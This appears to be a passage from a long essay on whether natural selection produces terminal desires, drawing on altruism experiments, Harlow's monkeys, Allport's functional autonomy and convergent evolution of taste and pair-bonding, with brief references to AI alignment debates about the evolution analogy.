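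Piccinini and Schulz make a good case against an egoist who calculates the benefits of every act of help. But a hedonist with a protected belief hardly calculates. She takes one fixed step, from wanting to avoid misery to wanting to help her child, and then plans as an altruist would. Skipping that step might save a little effort, and selection can sometimes act on small savings. But if animals disliked pain long before any of them wanted another's good, it might have been easier for evolution to add a link to that dislike than to produce a new ultimate desire. Piccinini and Schulz acknowledge that their argument isn't conclusive.

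### Would an altruist leave the room?

Experiments can test motives more directly by giving people a way to relieve their own distress without helping anyone. In *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981), the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues had 44 female college students watch another student receive electric shocks, then gave each of them a chance to take the remaining shocks in her place.

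Each of their two experiments had four conditions. The researchers influenced whether a student felt a lot of empathy for the victim or only a little, and they made it easy or difficult for the student to avoid watching the rest of the shocks if she refused to help. When leaving was easy, a student who only wanted to stop her own distress could simply leave, but one who wanted the victim to suffer less would gain nothing by leaving, since the shocks would continue.

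Macmillan's *People Help When Either Empathy or the Cost of Not Helping Is High* reports that students with little empathy helped only when refusing would make them suffer, while students with a lot of empathy helped whether or not they could easily escape. Only the low-empathy students behaved as people would if they wanted mainly to avoid an unpleasant sight, so the experiment is good evidence against the simplest egoistic explanation of empathic helping.

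The shock experiment is weaker evidence against Future Pain Hedonism. A student who leaves the room no longer has to watch the shocks, but she may expect to feel guilty all evening. If empathy makes her expect more guilt, then a highly empathetic hedonist would help even when she could easily leave. A hedonist with a protected belief might help even if the researchers could convince her that she would forget everything when she left.

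Sober and Wilson consider the experimental evidence for altruism inconclusive because they think new egoistic explanations can account for it. Defenders of the experiments reply that researchers have already ruled those explanations out. Each proposed motive can suggest a new experiment, as escaping distress did here, but the experiment can distinguish the motives only if they lead to different behaviour in a situation researchers can arrange. Also, the students were deciding whether to help a stranger, and parents could have a different motive for looking after their children.

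### Does a protected belief make a difference?

Suppose a mother can afford medicine for her sick child or a pill that would make her feel fine however ill the child became, but not both. An altruist would buy the medicine, while a hedonist who believed the pill would work would buy the pill. But a hedonist would also buy the medicine if no evidence could change her belief that neglecting the child would make her miserable. She and the altruist would then make the same choice whatever they were told about the pill.

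When nobody can take away a belief, changing what the person ultimately wants can give the same information as removing the belief would. If an operation made people stop minding feeling bad, the altruistic mother would still buy the medicine. The hedonist would still assume that neglect leads to misery, but she would have no reason to buy the medicine because misery would no longer matter to her.

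Almost all of our ancestors minded feeling bad, and none of them had the operation. If the two kinds of parent differed only in cases like this, their children were equally well cared for, and selection could not favour either kind. The difference may not matter for explaining why parental care evolved, but it would matter for predicting what the parents would do after a drug or an injury changed how much they minded their own pain.

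In Stich's terms, the hedonist with the protected belief has an instrumental desire, which distinguishes her from an altruist. If we instead called a desire terminal whenever no evidence could remove it, she would count as an altruist, and we would need another word for the difference that the operation reveals.

Beliefs can also vary in how strongly they resist revision. One mother might stop believing that neglect leads to misery after a single conversation, another after years of therapy, and a third never. All three would want to help as a means of avoiding misery, but the desire would be easy to remove in the first and permanent in the third. If selection favours reliability, it should favour mothers like the third over the first, and it could do so without making any of them want their children's welfare for its own sake.

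## What do human desires show?

Parents may want to help their children as an end in itself or only to avoid feeling miserable, but either way the desire is common because parents who had it left more descendants. Few parents who get up at night for a child do so in order to leave more descendants. Did selection, which favoured people for leaving descendants, also make them want to? If not, which of their other desires were they born with, and which did they acquire later?

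### Executing adaptations

Some biologists describe animals as if they pursued reproductive success. The primatologist Robin Dunbar, for example, suggested that the different societies within one species might all result from applying a single rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible, in different circumstances. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) reject this picture in *The Past Explains the Present*. An animal gets its genes at conception, and selection shaped those genes in earlier generations, without foresight of the conditions the animal would meet. Present selection will affect future animals, but it can't explain how today's animals work. If an animal's behaviour suits its present surroundings, and not by luck, that is because those surroundings resemble ancestral ones in the ways that matter to its design.

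Tooby and Cosmides also explain that people mistakenly credit animals with evolution's "goal" because they confuse two processes that both involve feedback. In selection, designs that do well become more common. In the animal, some parts of the brain represent a state of the world and adjust behaviour until that state comes about. Tooby and Cosmides don't object to talk of evolution's goal as a thought experiment. Physicists similarly say that a muon "wants" to decay, which is harmless as long as nobody takes it literally.

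In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) describe organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than [...] fitness-maximizers", an often-quoted phrase. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, applies this idea to taste. People who liked sugar and fat did well when calories were scarce, and their descendants still like ice cream now that calories are plentiful. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, if taste tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

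A dieter who learns that ice cream won't help her leave descendants wants it as much as before. This counts against the objection that executing adaptations may be how people maximize their expected fitness, in the way that we say a chess computer plays to win even though it only executes instructions. On that view, the desire for ice cream shows only that people's expectations are out of date. Correcting those expectations should then change the desire, just as a chess program picks another move once it calculates that the first would lose the queen.

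### Contraception and small families

The same test works for sex. Someone who wanted sex only as a means to children would lose interest in it while using a contraceptive she trusted. Many people use contraceptives to have sex without having children, so they must want sex for itself or for something else it brings.

They may still want children. In *The Moral Animal*, quoted by Econlib (2010), the journalist Robert Wright says that selection relied mainly on people loving sex and loving the baby who arrives nine months later. They didn't need to look forward to loving a baby, because before reliable contraception the desire for sex usually led to one.

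Birth rates show how far human desires have diverged from the reproductive success that natural selection favors. United Nations estimates from 2024 put the world average at about 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, roughly the number that keeps a population stable without migration. South Korea's rate was about 0.7 in 2023.

These averages are weaker evidence about what people want than the contraceptive test. Some people have fewer children than they would like because homes are expensive or because they met a partner late. Econlib also discusses the economist Robin Hanson, who suggests that energetic young people try to gain status by saving the world instead of having children. Having a small family could even be a sensible way to get more grandchildren, if children do much better later when more money is spent on each of them.

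Sperm donation is a clearer case, because it lets a man have more descendants with almost no effort or expense. A man who wanted as many as possible would donate to every clinic that would take his sperm. Some clinics even pay donors, but few men organize their lives around donating. Men may instead want a child to bring up, or a family, and a stranger's child with half their genes doesn't give them either.

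Contraception lets us distinguish a desire for sex from a desire for descendants. Some people object that it shows only that the environment has changed, but the change revealed a difference that already existed. The miser and the breadwinner, too, wanted different things before the currency collapsed, though they behaved alike until then. Under the old conditions, our ancestors' love of sex led to children, so nobody needed to want descendants as well. Someone who did want them, and who knew what a condom was for, would not use one merely because condoms had become cheap.

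Another objection concerns what evolution selected for. People who worry about AI often argue that evolution optimized humans for genetic fitness, that humans nevertheless don't pursue it, and that an AI trained towards some goal may therefore not pursue that goal either. In *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, Kaj Sotala calls the first step a technically incorrect shorthand and the second at least misleading. Selection spread particular traits, such as a liking for sugar, and fitness measures how well a trait spreads. If we call those traits the target, people look much closer to it, because they still like sugar, sex and babies. This redescription weakens the claim that something went wrong, but it doesn't make descendants one of the things people want.

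Contraception may not be new. According to *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old, and many premodern peoples knew of herbal methods. The post argues more broadly that evolution succeeded with humans by the measure of reproduction, since there are now so many of us. That seems right about the past. But wolves can also multiply without wanting to, so a large population shows only that its members' wants led to reproduction, not what those wants were.

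### Is love learned through food?

If people don't want descendants as such, they might still be born wanting many things, or only a few. Singh and colleagues describe the psychologist Clark Hull's influential theory that animals start with a handful of drives, such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain. Everything else that motivates them is a secondary reward, which they want because it has come to predict relief from one of these drives. On this theory, a baby loves its mother because she comes with milk.

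In *The Nature of Love*, Harlow (1958) tested this on newborn rhesus monkeys. He had noticed that infants raised in his laboratory clung to the cloth pads on their cage floors and threw tantrums when staff removed the pads for cleaning. So he built two kinds of artificial mother. One was a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth, and the other was bare wire mesh. Both were warm and could provide milk.

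Eight infant monkeys each had a cloth mother and a wire mother attached to their cage. Only the cloth mother gave milk to four of them, and only the wire mother to the other four. Harlow automatically recorded how long they spent on each. Over time, the wire-fed infants spent less time on the wire mother and more on the cloth mother, and the preference lasted through all 165 days of testing. If infants learned to love whatever feeds them, these infants should have grown fonder of the wire mother as they found out where the milk came from.

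The wire mother was also an adequate source of milk. Other infants, raised with only a wire mother, drank as much and gained as much weight as those raised with only a cloth one.

Harlow then frightened the infants with objects such as a moving toy bear. They ran to the cloth mother regardless of which mother had fed them. He also put four of them in an unfamiliar room repeatedly over eight weeks. When the cloth mother was there, they clutched it, explored a little and came back to it. Without it, they often froze, rocked or ran about screaming, and their distress scores were twice as high. The wire mother didn't comfort infants in that room, even those it had fed.

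These results are strong evidence against milk as the source of the attachment, but they don't show that love for a particular mother is inborn. Harlow raised four more infants without an artificial mother. When he gave them both kinds at 250 days old, they screamed and kept as far away as they could. Within ten days they were spending about nine hours a day on the cloth mother and less than an hour and a half on the wire one. They became attached to the cloth mother only after getting used to it, though they may have been born liking something soft to cling to.

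One of Harlow's infant monkeys is another example. It was born a month early, before his team had finished designing a head for its cloth mother, so the mother had a plain wooden ball instead. After 180 days, the team gave the infant two new mothers with painted faces. It turned both heads around so that it could see only the blank side, and did so again whenever someone turned them back. Later it took the heads off. This was only one monkey, but selection is very unlikely to have given it a preference for mothers without faces.

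The cloth mother may still have been a secondary reward, valued because she predicted contact rather than milk. In a related test, Harlow put her under a clear plastic box, where the infants could see her but not touch her. They were upset at first, then settled down and used the box as a base for playing. They were only slightly more distressed than when they could hold her. The sight of her had become comforting, either because it predicted contact or because they now wanted her near for her own sake.

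Harlow leaned towards the second kind of explanation because the monkeys' affection lasted. Secondary rewards based on food lose their force fairly quickly when the food stops, but his monkeys still sought the cloth mother in tests over six months after he separated them from her. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of the two mothers. The monkeys got to hold her again in some of those tests, which may have maintained the link between her and contact. Harlow himself says that learned fears can last just as long, so a lasting response may still be learned.

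### Is curiosity learned through food?

Harlow had already found another motive that didn't fit. According to Singh and colleagues, the term "intrinsically motivated" first appeared in his 1950 paper on monkeys that worked for hours on complicated mechanical puzzles with no food or other outside reward. He concluded that they had a drive to manipulate things.

Robert Butler found something similar when he shut adult monkeys in a dimly lit box with a door they could open. They opened it repeatedly for hours, just to see out. Harlow's group usually tested infants from ten days old, but one three-day-old opened the door within half an hour of its first test. Monkeys looked out many times even when there was only an empty box to see.

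In another test, young monkeys had to undo three fastenings to get into a compartment. Before each attempt, they could see whether the cloth mother was inside. While they still lived with her, they worked on the fastenings just as much when the compartment was empty. After Harlow separated them from her, they worked much harder when she was inside. So both motives can produce the same behavior, and the monkeys' circumstances had to change before the test could distinguish them.

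The monkeys probably didn't become curious by learning that exploring leads to food, since a three-day-old monkey has had very little time to learn this. Singh and colleagues make the same argument about children, who explore soon after birth. They add that a secondary reward stops being rewarding unless it is sometimes paired with the primary one, whereas the chance to explore keeps its appeal. Hungry rats will sometimes explore a new place instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to get there.

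Curiosity is still useful, because an animal that has explored its surroundings knows where to find food and where to run. But this usefulness seems to have favored curiosity through selection over many generations, rather than through each animal's own experience of being fed. Curiosity would then be a primary reward, much like the one that kept the simulated agent moving between corridors in search of worms.

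### From monkeys to people

Harlow used monkeys because newborn humans can't move well enough to go to one mother or the other. By the time they can, they have had so many different experiences that nobody can tell which ones mattered. From watching both, he claimed that monkeys and humans show no fundamental differences in nursing, clinging or early exploration, but his experiments didn't test this.

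The monkey result still matters for humans because Hull's theory was supposed to cover both animals and people, and it gives no reason why an infant monkey should prefer the mother that doesn't feed it. Anyone who still claims that human babies love their mothers only for the milk needs evidence specific to humans. Everyday evidence points the other way, since children get attached to blankets and soft toys that have never fed them.

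Harlow found that touch mattered enormously and milk hardly at all, but he studied only a few caged monkeys, and the size of the effect may differ in human babies. They are less mature at birth than monkeys and depend on their parents for much longer, so they have more time to learn from being fed, talked to and smiled at. Harlow also expected faces, voices and rocking to matter.

### When a means outlives its purpose

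In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argued that adults acquire endlessly varied ends that start as means and persist without their original purpose. He called this functional autonomy. His examples include a miser who learned thrift when he was poor and keeps hoarding after he is rich, and a sailor who went to sea to earn a living, became a wealthy banker, and still longs for the sea. Allport compared such a motive to a tree that grew from a seed but no longer gets nourishment from it.

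Allport thought experiments supported him. Factory workers who had sped up to earn a bonus kept the faster pace after the bonus ended. Rats that had learned a habit while hungry often performed it when they were full. Other rats, trained on a long path, kept using it for a while after learning a shorter one. In another study, the researcher painted rats' ears with an irritating liquid twice in four days, and the rats began to clean them. A month after the study began, they were still cleaning their ears more than other rats did, although the ears looked normal under a microscope.

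These examples show behaviour outliving its purpose, but they may not show wanting. A rat can take the long path out of habit, triggered by the familiar place. We could tell a miser from someone in a rut by offering him the same money for completely different work. He will change jobs if he wants money, but if he only has the habit of going to the workshop, he will keep turning up there whether or not anyone pays him. Allport reports no such test on the rats. His stories about people do describe wanting, but they are not experiments.

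The psychologist William McDougall asked why we don't develop a passion for getting dressed if practising a means turns it into an end. Allport answered that a skill drives us only until we have mastered it. A toddler walks for the sake of walking, while an adult walks to get to the shop. Scholars and artists never finish, because there is always more to learn or a better picture to paint. A fortune is never finished either, which may be one reason misers are such a familiar example of a means becoming an end.

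The rival view is that the miser's money never stopped being a secondary reward. Psychologists have long studied how people acquire values by linking new things to old rewards and by learning from others (Rigoli, 2025, *Cultural Incentive Learning*). If the rival view is right, the sailor's longing should fade if the sea no longer brings him anything he likes. Allport considered a behaviourist reply to such cases, that chance cues revive an old desire. For example, an angler who always fished in fine June weather might feel like fishing whenever the sun comes out. Allport thought this reply trivial, because people with a real interest seek out what they want without waiting for a cue, and overcome obstacles to get it.

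Defenders of the secondary-reward view have a better answer than sunshine, at least about money. Cash still predicts food, safety, comfort and other people's respect. The rich miser may not need more of it, but in his experience money has never stopped being paired with good things. A sailor may likewise miss the company and the freedom as much as the water. Allport's examples rarely include a case where the rewards clearly stop and the desire continues, which is what would distinguish the two views. Even a currency collapse might not distinguish them, because the miser's belief that money will bring him something better could be as hard to remove as the protected belief of Stich's mother.

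If Allport is right, the same pressure can leave people with different terminal values. The miser and the breadwinner both had to earn money, but only the miser came to love it for its own sake. Allport saw this as a strength of his theory, since he wanted to explain why no two personalities are alike.

### How much comes from the genes?

Alex Turner, who led the work on power-seeking policies, and Quintin Pope, another AI alignment researcher, go further than Allport and argue that people learn most of their values during their lives. Genes can build a simple reward for sweetness or a penalty for pain. But a child forms concepts such as "my brother" or "honesty" only after birth, and where they end up in the brain isn't fixed in advance, so genes can't simply attach a reward to honesty. The child has to learn to value it, starting from the simple rewards.

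Evolution keeps or discards whole genomes, while engineers training a neural network adjust its connections directly. Turner and Pope think training is more like learning within a lifetime. If so, the fact that people don't want descendants is weaker evidence about training than it seems. A better comparison might be a child who finds something sweet rewarding and, unsurprisingly, then wants more sweets.

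Pope's essay on the comparison is mainly about abilities, not wants. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he points out that in most species, what an animal has learned is lost when it dies, and only its genes carry over. According to the summary in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, he thinks human abilities then grew so fast because culture let people keep part of what earlier generations had learned. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he concludes that evolution is a bad model for how AI systems will gain abilities. Critics reply that genes were never the only channel, since animals also teach their young, the young imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams.

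Critics reply more directly about values that even if a lifetime of learning shapes most human wants, selection supplied the rewards that guided the learning. We can also ask what evolution has made animals in general want, which takes us back to hungry wolves. Some people also care a great deal about their family line and descendants they will never meet. This seems surprisingly close to what selection favoured, and it isn't obvious how a liking for sweetness and warmth would lead to it. Perhaps people learn it through praise from parents and grandparents.

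Whether values are "mostly" learned depends on what we count. Harlow's infants had to learn to love a particular cloth mother. They learned to because soft things felt good to hold, a feeling they probably didn't have to learn. Nearly all the things an adult cares about are learned, but many of the rewards that taught her to care may be inborn.

To understand how shared pressure affects ends, it is more useful to compare individuals who have the same inborn rewards and learn in similar surroundings. All eight of Harlow's infant monkeys with two surrogate mothers came to prefer the cloth one. But being raised with a cloth mother whose head had no face was enough to give one monkey a lasting preference for a faceless mother.

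### Will people come to want descendants?

Selection hasn't made people want descendants directly, but Hanson thinks it eventually will. In a 1997 email, *Re: Evolved Preferences*, he suggested that long-run reproductive success had so far been too abstract for genes to encode, so they had encoded more direct desires that served it. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson (2021) argues that this won't last, because human brains can think abstractly. Our present mess of habits and desires works about as well as a direct desire for descendants would, but only in environments like those that produced it. When environments vary and change, someone who simply wants descendants can work out afresh what to do. He therefore expects that, with enough further selection, our descendants will know that they value having descendants. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

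Hanson expects this under almost any social arrangement. If a government decided who could have children, selection would favour people who were good at winning its approval, but they would want that approval as a means to having children. He also warns altruists that kindness can be self-defeating. Someone who has fewer children because they built a useful bridge leaves fewer people inclined to build bridges. The only way out he sees is for a strong government over all of civilization to stop or nearly stop evolution, and he thinks such a civilization would risk slowly rotting. In a later note, he adds that there may be many stable outcomes, including some where maximizing reproduction also serves other values, though these might be hard to sustain.

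Hanson's argument depends on people being good at predicting what leads to descendants. The forager who liked fruit and the woman storing food for the winter needed their extra wants only because of what they didn't know. Their descendants can look much of it up. If science keeps filling such gaps, extra wants become less useful and Hanson's prediction becomes more plausible. If the world gets more complicated faster than people learn to understand it, those who want only descendants may lose out to people with good instincts.

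Selection could also raise the birth rate more simply, by giving people a stronger love of babies or a dislike of contraception, without making anyone want descendants in the abstract. Hanson could answer that these fixes would fail again when conditions changed, for example if someone started selling convincing robot babies. That may be so, but each fix could last a long time, and selection favors traits that work under current conditions even if they will fail later.

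Low birth rates don't refute Hanson, because an average can be low while a small group is growing fast. Suppose 1% of a population has three children per woman and everyone else has 1.5. If all their children grow up, marry within the group, and have equally large families, the 1% doubles relative to the rest every generation. After seven generations, or about 200 years, the group makes up 56% of the population. For most of the first century, the national birth rate would barely rise.

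But if only half of the group's children kept its ways, the group wouldn't gain on the rest at all. So the birth rate matters less than how reliably children take after their parents, whether through genes or upbringing. Even an extreme figure for one country in one year is almost no evidence of that. Measuring it would mean following families over several generations, and habits around family size can change faster than that.

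Even perfect records of who had how many children would not show what the parents wanted. A mother of eight may want descendants, love babies, or belong to a church that forbids contraception, and selection would favour all three equally if they led to the same number of grandchildren. We could try to tell these apart by asking whether she would donate eggs to strangers she will never meet. Of the three, only wanting descendants for their own sake would give her a reason to say yes, though she might also agree out of kindness.

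## Do separate lineages under the same pressure come to want the same things?

Nearly everyone loves their children, enjoys sweet food and resents being cheated, but this doesn't show that any creature with our problems would come to want the same things. All living people share ancestors who lived within the last few hundred thousand years and presumably loved their children too, so we may have inherited these wants from them. To find out how a pressure affects wants, we have to look at lineages that faced it separately and see whether they show convergent evolution, the independent appearance of a similar trait.

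### Sixty societies

Anthropologists have long had a smaller version of this problem, which they call Galton's problem. In 1889, Francis Galton objected to a comparison of marriage customs around the world because some of the societies might have copied a custom from their neighbours or inherited it from a common parent society. If so, they weren't separate cases.

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) studied 60 societies from six regions, which earlier researchers had selected to be as independent of one another as possible. They think morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, so they predicted that people everywhere would approve of helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property.

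They went through 3,460 paragraphs from 603 ethnographic sources and found 962 moral judgements about these seven kinds of behaviour, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk, a Pacific island people, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. In seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk approved of respect for property.

The study gives stronger evidence that no society condemns these behaviours than that every society approves of them. The researchers found approval of respecting property in 54 societies, helping relatives in 47, and dividing disputed resources in only nine. Some of the gaps probably come from what ethnographers happened to write down, since the researchers found more of the seven morals in societies with more text. The coding also made approval easy to find, because mentions of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted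 as approval, and people rarely use such words for things they condemn.

Even universal approval wouldn't show that people want these things for their own sake. A woman who cares only about her own goods still has a reason to praise honesty, because she wants her neighbours to leave her goods alone. In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom objects that Curry and colleagues don't explain the mental mechanisms behind moral judgements. In another comment, the philosopher David Wong suggests that humans may have evolved to find relationships satisfying for their own sake. He may be right, but a paragraph praising a loyal friend would look much the same if people valued loyalty only because it is useful.

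Curry and colleagues admit that their sample doesn't completely solve Galton's problem. But even 60 societies that had never met would have inherited the same kind of brain, so the study can't show what another species would value. It does count against the view that a culture can teach people to value anything at all, though it leaves room for disagreement among humans. The researchers had the impression that societies differed in whether they put family or group first, and in whether they demanded revenge or preferred to keep the peace.

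### Losing the taste for sugar

Taste is easier to compare across species because biologists can sequence the genes involved, estimate when they changed, and test which drinks the animals prefer. Sweet taste is also a standard example of a primary reward.

Most mammals detect sugar with a receptor made of two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3. T1R3 also pairs with a third protein, T1R1, to detect umami, the savoury taste of amino acids. Li, Li and colleagues (2005) found in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar* that domestic cats have a working gene for T1R3 but a broken one for T1R2. The broken gene is missing 247 letters of DNA and contains several signals that would stop a cell from finishing the protein. They found no trace of the T1R2 protein in cats' taste buds. Cats like some amino acids and avoid bitter things, but according to *Cats and Carbohydrates*,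 they don't distinguish sugar water from plain water when offered both.

Li and colleagues then checked six more domestic cats, a tiger and a cheetah, and found the same 247 letters missing in all of them. The three species almost certainly inherited the damage from one ancestor, so they count as a single case. Whales are similar. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2014), in *Massive Losses of Taste Receptor Genes in Toothed and Baleen Whales*, examined 12 species and found that every sweet, umami and bitter receptor gene they could copy was broken. The whales shared a stop signal in ten of the 13 genes, so the losses probably happened in their common ancestor.

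Other meat-eaters lost the receptor independently. Jiang, Josue and colleagues (2012), in *Major taste loss in carnivorous mammals*, studied 12 more species and found a broken T1R2 gene in seven. Milius lists them as spotted hyenas, Asian small-clawed otters, sea lions, two kinds of seal, and two catlike hunters, the fossa and the banded linsang. All seven eat meat or fish, and a different mutation broke the gene in each. The animals' behaviour matched their genes. National Geographic's *A lack of taste* reports that the small-clawed otter drank sugar water no more often than plain water, while the spectacled bear, which has a working gene, clearly preferred the sugar.

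Bats show the same pattern. According to *From the ultrasonic to the infrared*, researchers sequenced part of the T1R2 gene in 42 species with varied diets and found it intact in all but the three vampire bat species, which live on blood.

But natural selection probably didn't favour indifference to sugar in any of these animals. *Role of feeding specialization in taste receptor loss* describes such losses as a release from constraint. If an animal never eats sugar, a mutation that breaks its sugar receptor does no harm and can spread by chance. So these lineages became alike because a pressure had stopped acting on them.

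This would also explain why some meat-eaters can still taste sugar. The ferret and the Canadian otter have working genes for it, and *A Matter of Taste* suggests that factors besides diet affect whether a species keeps them. Perhaps a mutation that disables the gene hasn't yet spread, or the gene has another use. Diet also fails to predict some losses. Seals and sea lions live on protein, yet their umami genes are broken. Sato and Wolsan (2012), in *Loss or major reduction of umami taste sensation in pinnipeds*, call this surprising and tentatively link it to life in the sea. *The loss of taste genes in cetaceans* points out that sea lions and dolphins swallow their food whole, so they may have little use for any sense of taste.

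Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether the ancestors of cats gave up plants before or after the gene broke. If they gave up plants first, their diet changed their taste, but if the gene broke first, a chance mutation may have made them lose interest in fruit and turn to meat. An animal's wants affect where it lives and what it eats, and so which pressures act on its descendants. We therefore can't always assume that the pressure caused the wants.

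Losing a receptor may also be different from losing a desire, as someone who goes deaf may still love music. Zhao and colleagues (2003) put an artificial receptor into the cells that mice normally use to detect sweetness. The receptor responded to a synthetic drug that ordinary mice can't taste, and the altered mice were strongly attracted to water containing the drug. It seems that the liking depends on how these cells connect to the brain, and that the receptor only determines what triggers it. If those connections have survived in cats, a cat with a repaired receptor might like sugar at once.

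### Getting it back

Birds descend from meat-eating dinosaurs and seem to have lost T1R2 long ago. *Evolution of sweet taste perception in hummingbirds* (Baldwin, Toda and colleagues, 2014) looked for the gene in ten bird genomes and found it in none. Yet hummingbirds live on nectar and strongly prefer sugar water to plain water. Their closest relatives, the swifts, eat insects.

The researchers tested taste receptors from several birds in lab-grown cells. The umami receptors of chickens and swifts responded to amino acids but not to sugars. In hummingbirds, the same receptor responded to several sugars and only weakly to some amino acids. The researchers then swapped parts of the chicken and hummingbird versions of T1R3. Changing 19 of the protein's building blocks made a largely chicken-like version respond to sugar when paired with hummingbird T1R1. None of the smaller sets of changes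 they tried had the same effect.

*Synergism, Bifunctionality, and the Evolution of a Gradual Sensory Trade-off* describes how researchers reconstructed two ancient umami receptors to date when the hummingbird lineage's receptor began responding strongly to sugars. The receptor of the last ancestor hummingbirds shared with swifts, at least 42 million years ago, did not, but the receptor of the last common ancestor of all hummingbirds, at least 22 million years ago, did. Songbirds acquired a sugar response independently, through changes to the same receptor.

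These gains are better evidence than the losses that a shared pressure can produce a shared liking. A receptor can break by chance, but 19 changes that work together are unlikely to arise by chance alone, and Baldwin and colleagues found signs of selection on the hummingbird genes. But both groups of birds started with a receptor that already made amino acids attractive. Selection may have extended this old liking to sugar instead of producing a new one. According to National Geographic, hummingbirds may not be able to tell sweet from umami, so nectar might taste to them much as insects taste to a swift.

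A liking for sweetness is much like a terminal value. A researcher quoted in Harvard Medical School's *How hummingbirds evolved to detect sweetness* (2014) calls the taste system "a really direct line to pleasure and aversion". Baldwin and colleagues tested whether hummingbirds drink for the taste by offering them erythritol, a sweetener that activates their receptor but provides no usable energy. Captive ruby-throated hummingbirds drank as much of it as of ordinary sugar, and wild Anna's hummingbirds liked the two about equally. The captive birds stopped drinking plain water after three or four licks, in about a quarter of a second, so they can't have been reacting to the effects of a meal.

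The birds may still have learned to like sweetness because it had always come with energy, as a dog learns to like a trainer's click. The tests were short, and each used only three or four captive birds. Researchers could test for this learning by feeding birds well on unsweetened food for months, with erythritol always available. If the birds kept drinking the erythritol, it would be more likely that they liked sweetness for its own sake.

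Even an inborn taste isn't the same as a terminal value. A diabetic may enjoy cake as much as anyone and still, on the whole, want not to eat it.

Hummingbirds and humans both like sugar, but they respond differently to artificial sweeteners. Aspartame tastes sweet to us, but it doesn't activate the hummingbird receptor, and the birds much prefer sugar. Sucralose does activate the receptor, yet wild birds rejected it, even mixed with sugar, so other receptors must also affect what they like.

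### Staying with a partner

Some animals stay with one mate, with whom they defend a territory and often raise young. According to *What's in a Moment*, about 90% of bird species are monogamous in roughly this sense, compared with 4–5% of mammals, and monogamy also occurs in some insects, lizards and fish. Like the taste for sugar, it has evolved many times, though wanting a partner is more complicated than wanting a drink.

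Ecology seems to explain much of the pattern. *The neural circuits of monogamous behavior* connects monogamy in prairie voles with the scarcity of good territories and food where they live. Meadow and montane voles, which are in the same genus, live where food is plentiful and are not monogamous. So a vole's family life can resemble a songbird's and differ from that of its close relatives.

Young, Ferkin and colleagues (2019), in *Conserved transcriptomic profiles underpin monogamy across vertebrates*, asked whether the brains of such distant species had changed in similar ways. They compared gene activity in the brains of breeding males from five pairs of species, one pair each of mice, voles, songbirds, frogs and cichlid fish. Each pair had one monogamous species and one non-monogamous species. The voles were prairie and meadow voles, and the frogs were mimic and strawberry poison frogs,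 according to PBS's *Does A Universal Genetic Recipe for Monogamy Exist?*

Gene activity was related to how the animals mated, while the time since two species separated didn't explain how similar they were. Scientific American reports that the team found 24 genes whose activity was strongly associated with monogamy, including some involved in learning and memory. Five pairs are not many, though. If a gene's activity were equally likely to go up or down in each monogamous species, it would change in the same direction in all five about one time in 16, so more than 60 of every 1,000 such genes would do so by chance. The best check would be whether the same 24 genes also change in new pairs of species.

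Even if they do, the changes wouldn't be completely independent. Fish and voles last shared an ancestor more than 400 million years ago, but both inherited versions of these genes from it, along with some of the brain regions and hormones that affect social behaviour. This shared inheritance makes similarities between them weaker evidence of what the pressure alone can do. The monogamous insects would be a better test because their brains are so different.

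We also can't learn from the gene study what the animals want. A male that stays near his mate may want to be with her, to hold the territory, or to keep other males away from her. In TheScienceBreaker, the lead author links the shared pattern to the tolerance that animals need to form a pair and raise young together, which doesn't necessarily include sexual fidelity. A male could become tolerant just by losing an urge to drive others away, without wanting anything new.

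Laboratory tests suggest that prairie voles want to be near their partners and don't merely tolerate them. Researchers often tether a vole's partner at one end of a box and a stranger at the other, and voles usually spend much more time huddled with the partner. The box has no territory to defend and no young to feed, so the vole's wish to be near its partner doesn't seem to depend on the benefits that probably made pairing worthwhile for its ancestors. The vole may still expect warmth or safety from a familiar animal.

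Play may have evolved independently in even more distantly related animals. Harlow's monkeys worked on puzzles without a reward, and some insects may do something similar. In *Do bumble bees play?*, Galpayage Dona and colleagues (2022) let 45 bumblebees walk to their food along a clear path with small wooden balls on either side. The bees often left the path to roll the balls without any reward, and one bee did so 117 times. The last common ancestor of bees and monkeys lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system, so it is unlikely to have passed a love of play down to both. But the ball-rolling could instead be a foraging or nest-cleaning habit that the balls happened to trigger.

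### Would evolution repeat itself?

Biologists have argued about convergence on a much larger scale. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the tape of life from the time of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed about 500 million years old. He thought luck had largely decided which of its animals left descendants, so a replay would have different survivors and probably nothing like a human.

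Simon Conway Morris studied the same fossils and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he lists many cases of separate lineages evolving similar features, such as the camera-like eyes of octopuses and vertebrates. He argues that evolution keeps finding the same designs because only a few work well, and that something like us was therefore almost bound to appear.

Some repetitions are better evidence than others, so a long list of them can't settle this question. The philosopher Russell Powell argues in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020) that when two lineages arrive at the same trait using machinery inherited from a common ancestor, the result may depend on the accident that gave them that machinery. A repetition is stronger evidence when the lineages started with different machinery. By this standard, the sugar receptors of hummingbirds and songbirds are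 weaker evidence than they first appear, because both groups altered the same inherited receptor. A sweet tooth in an animal with no related receptor would be stronger evidence.

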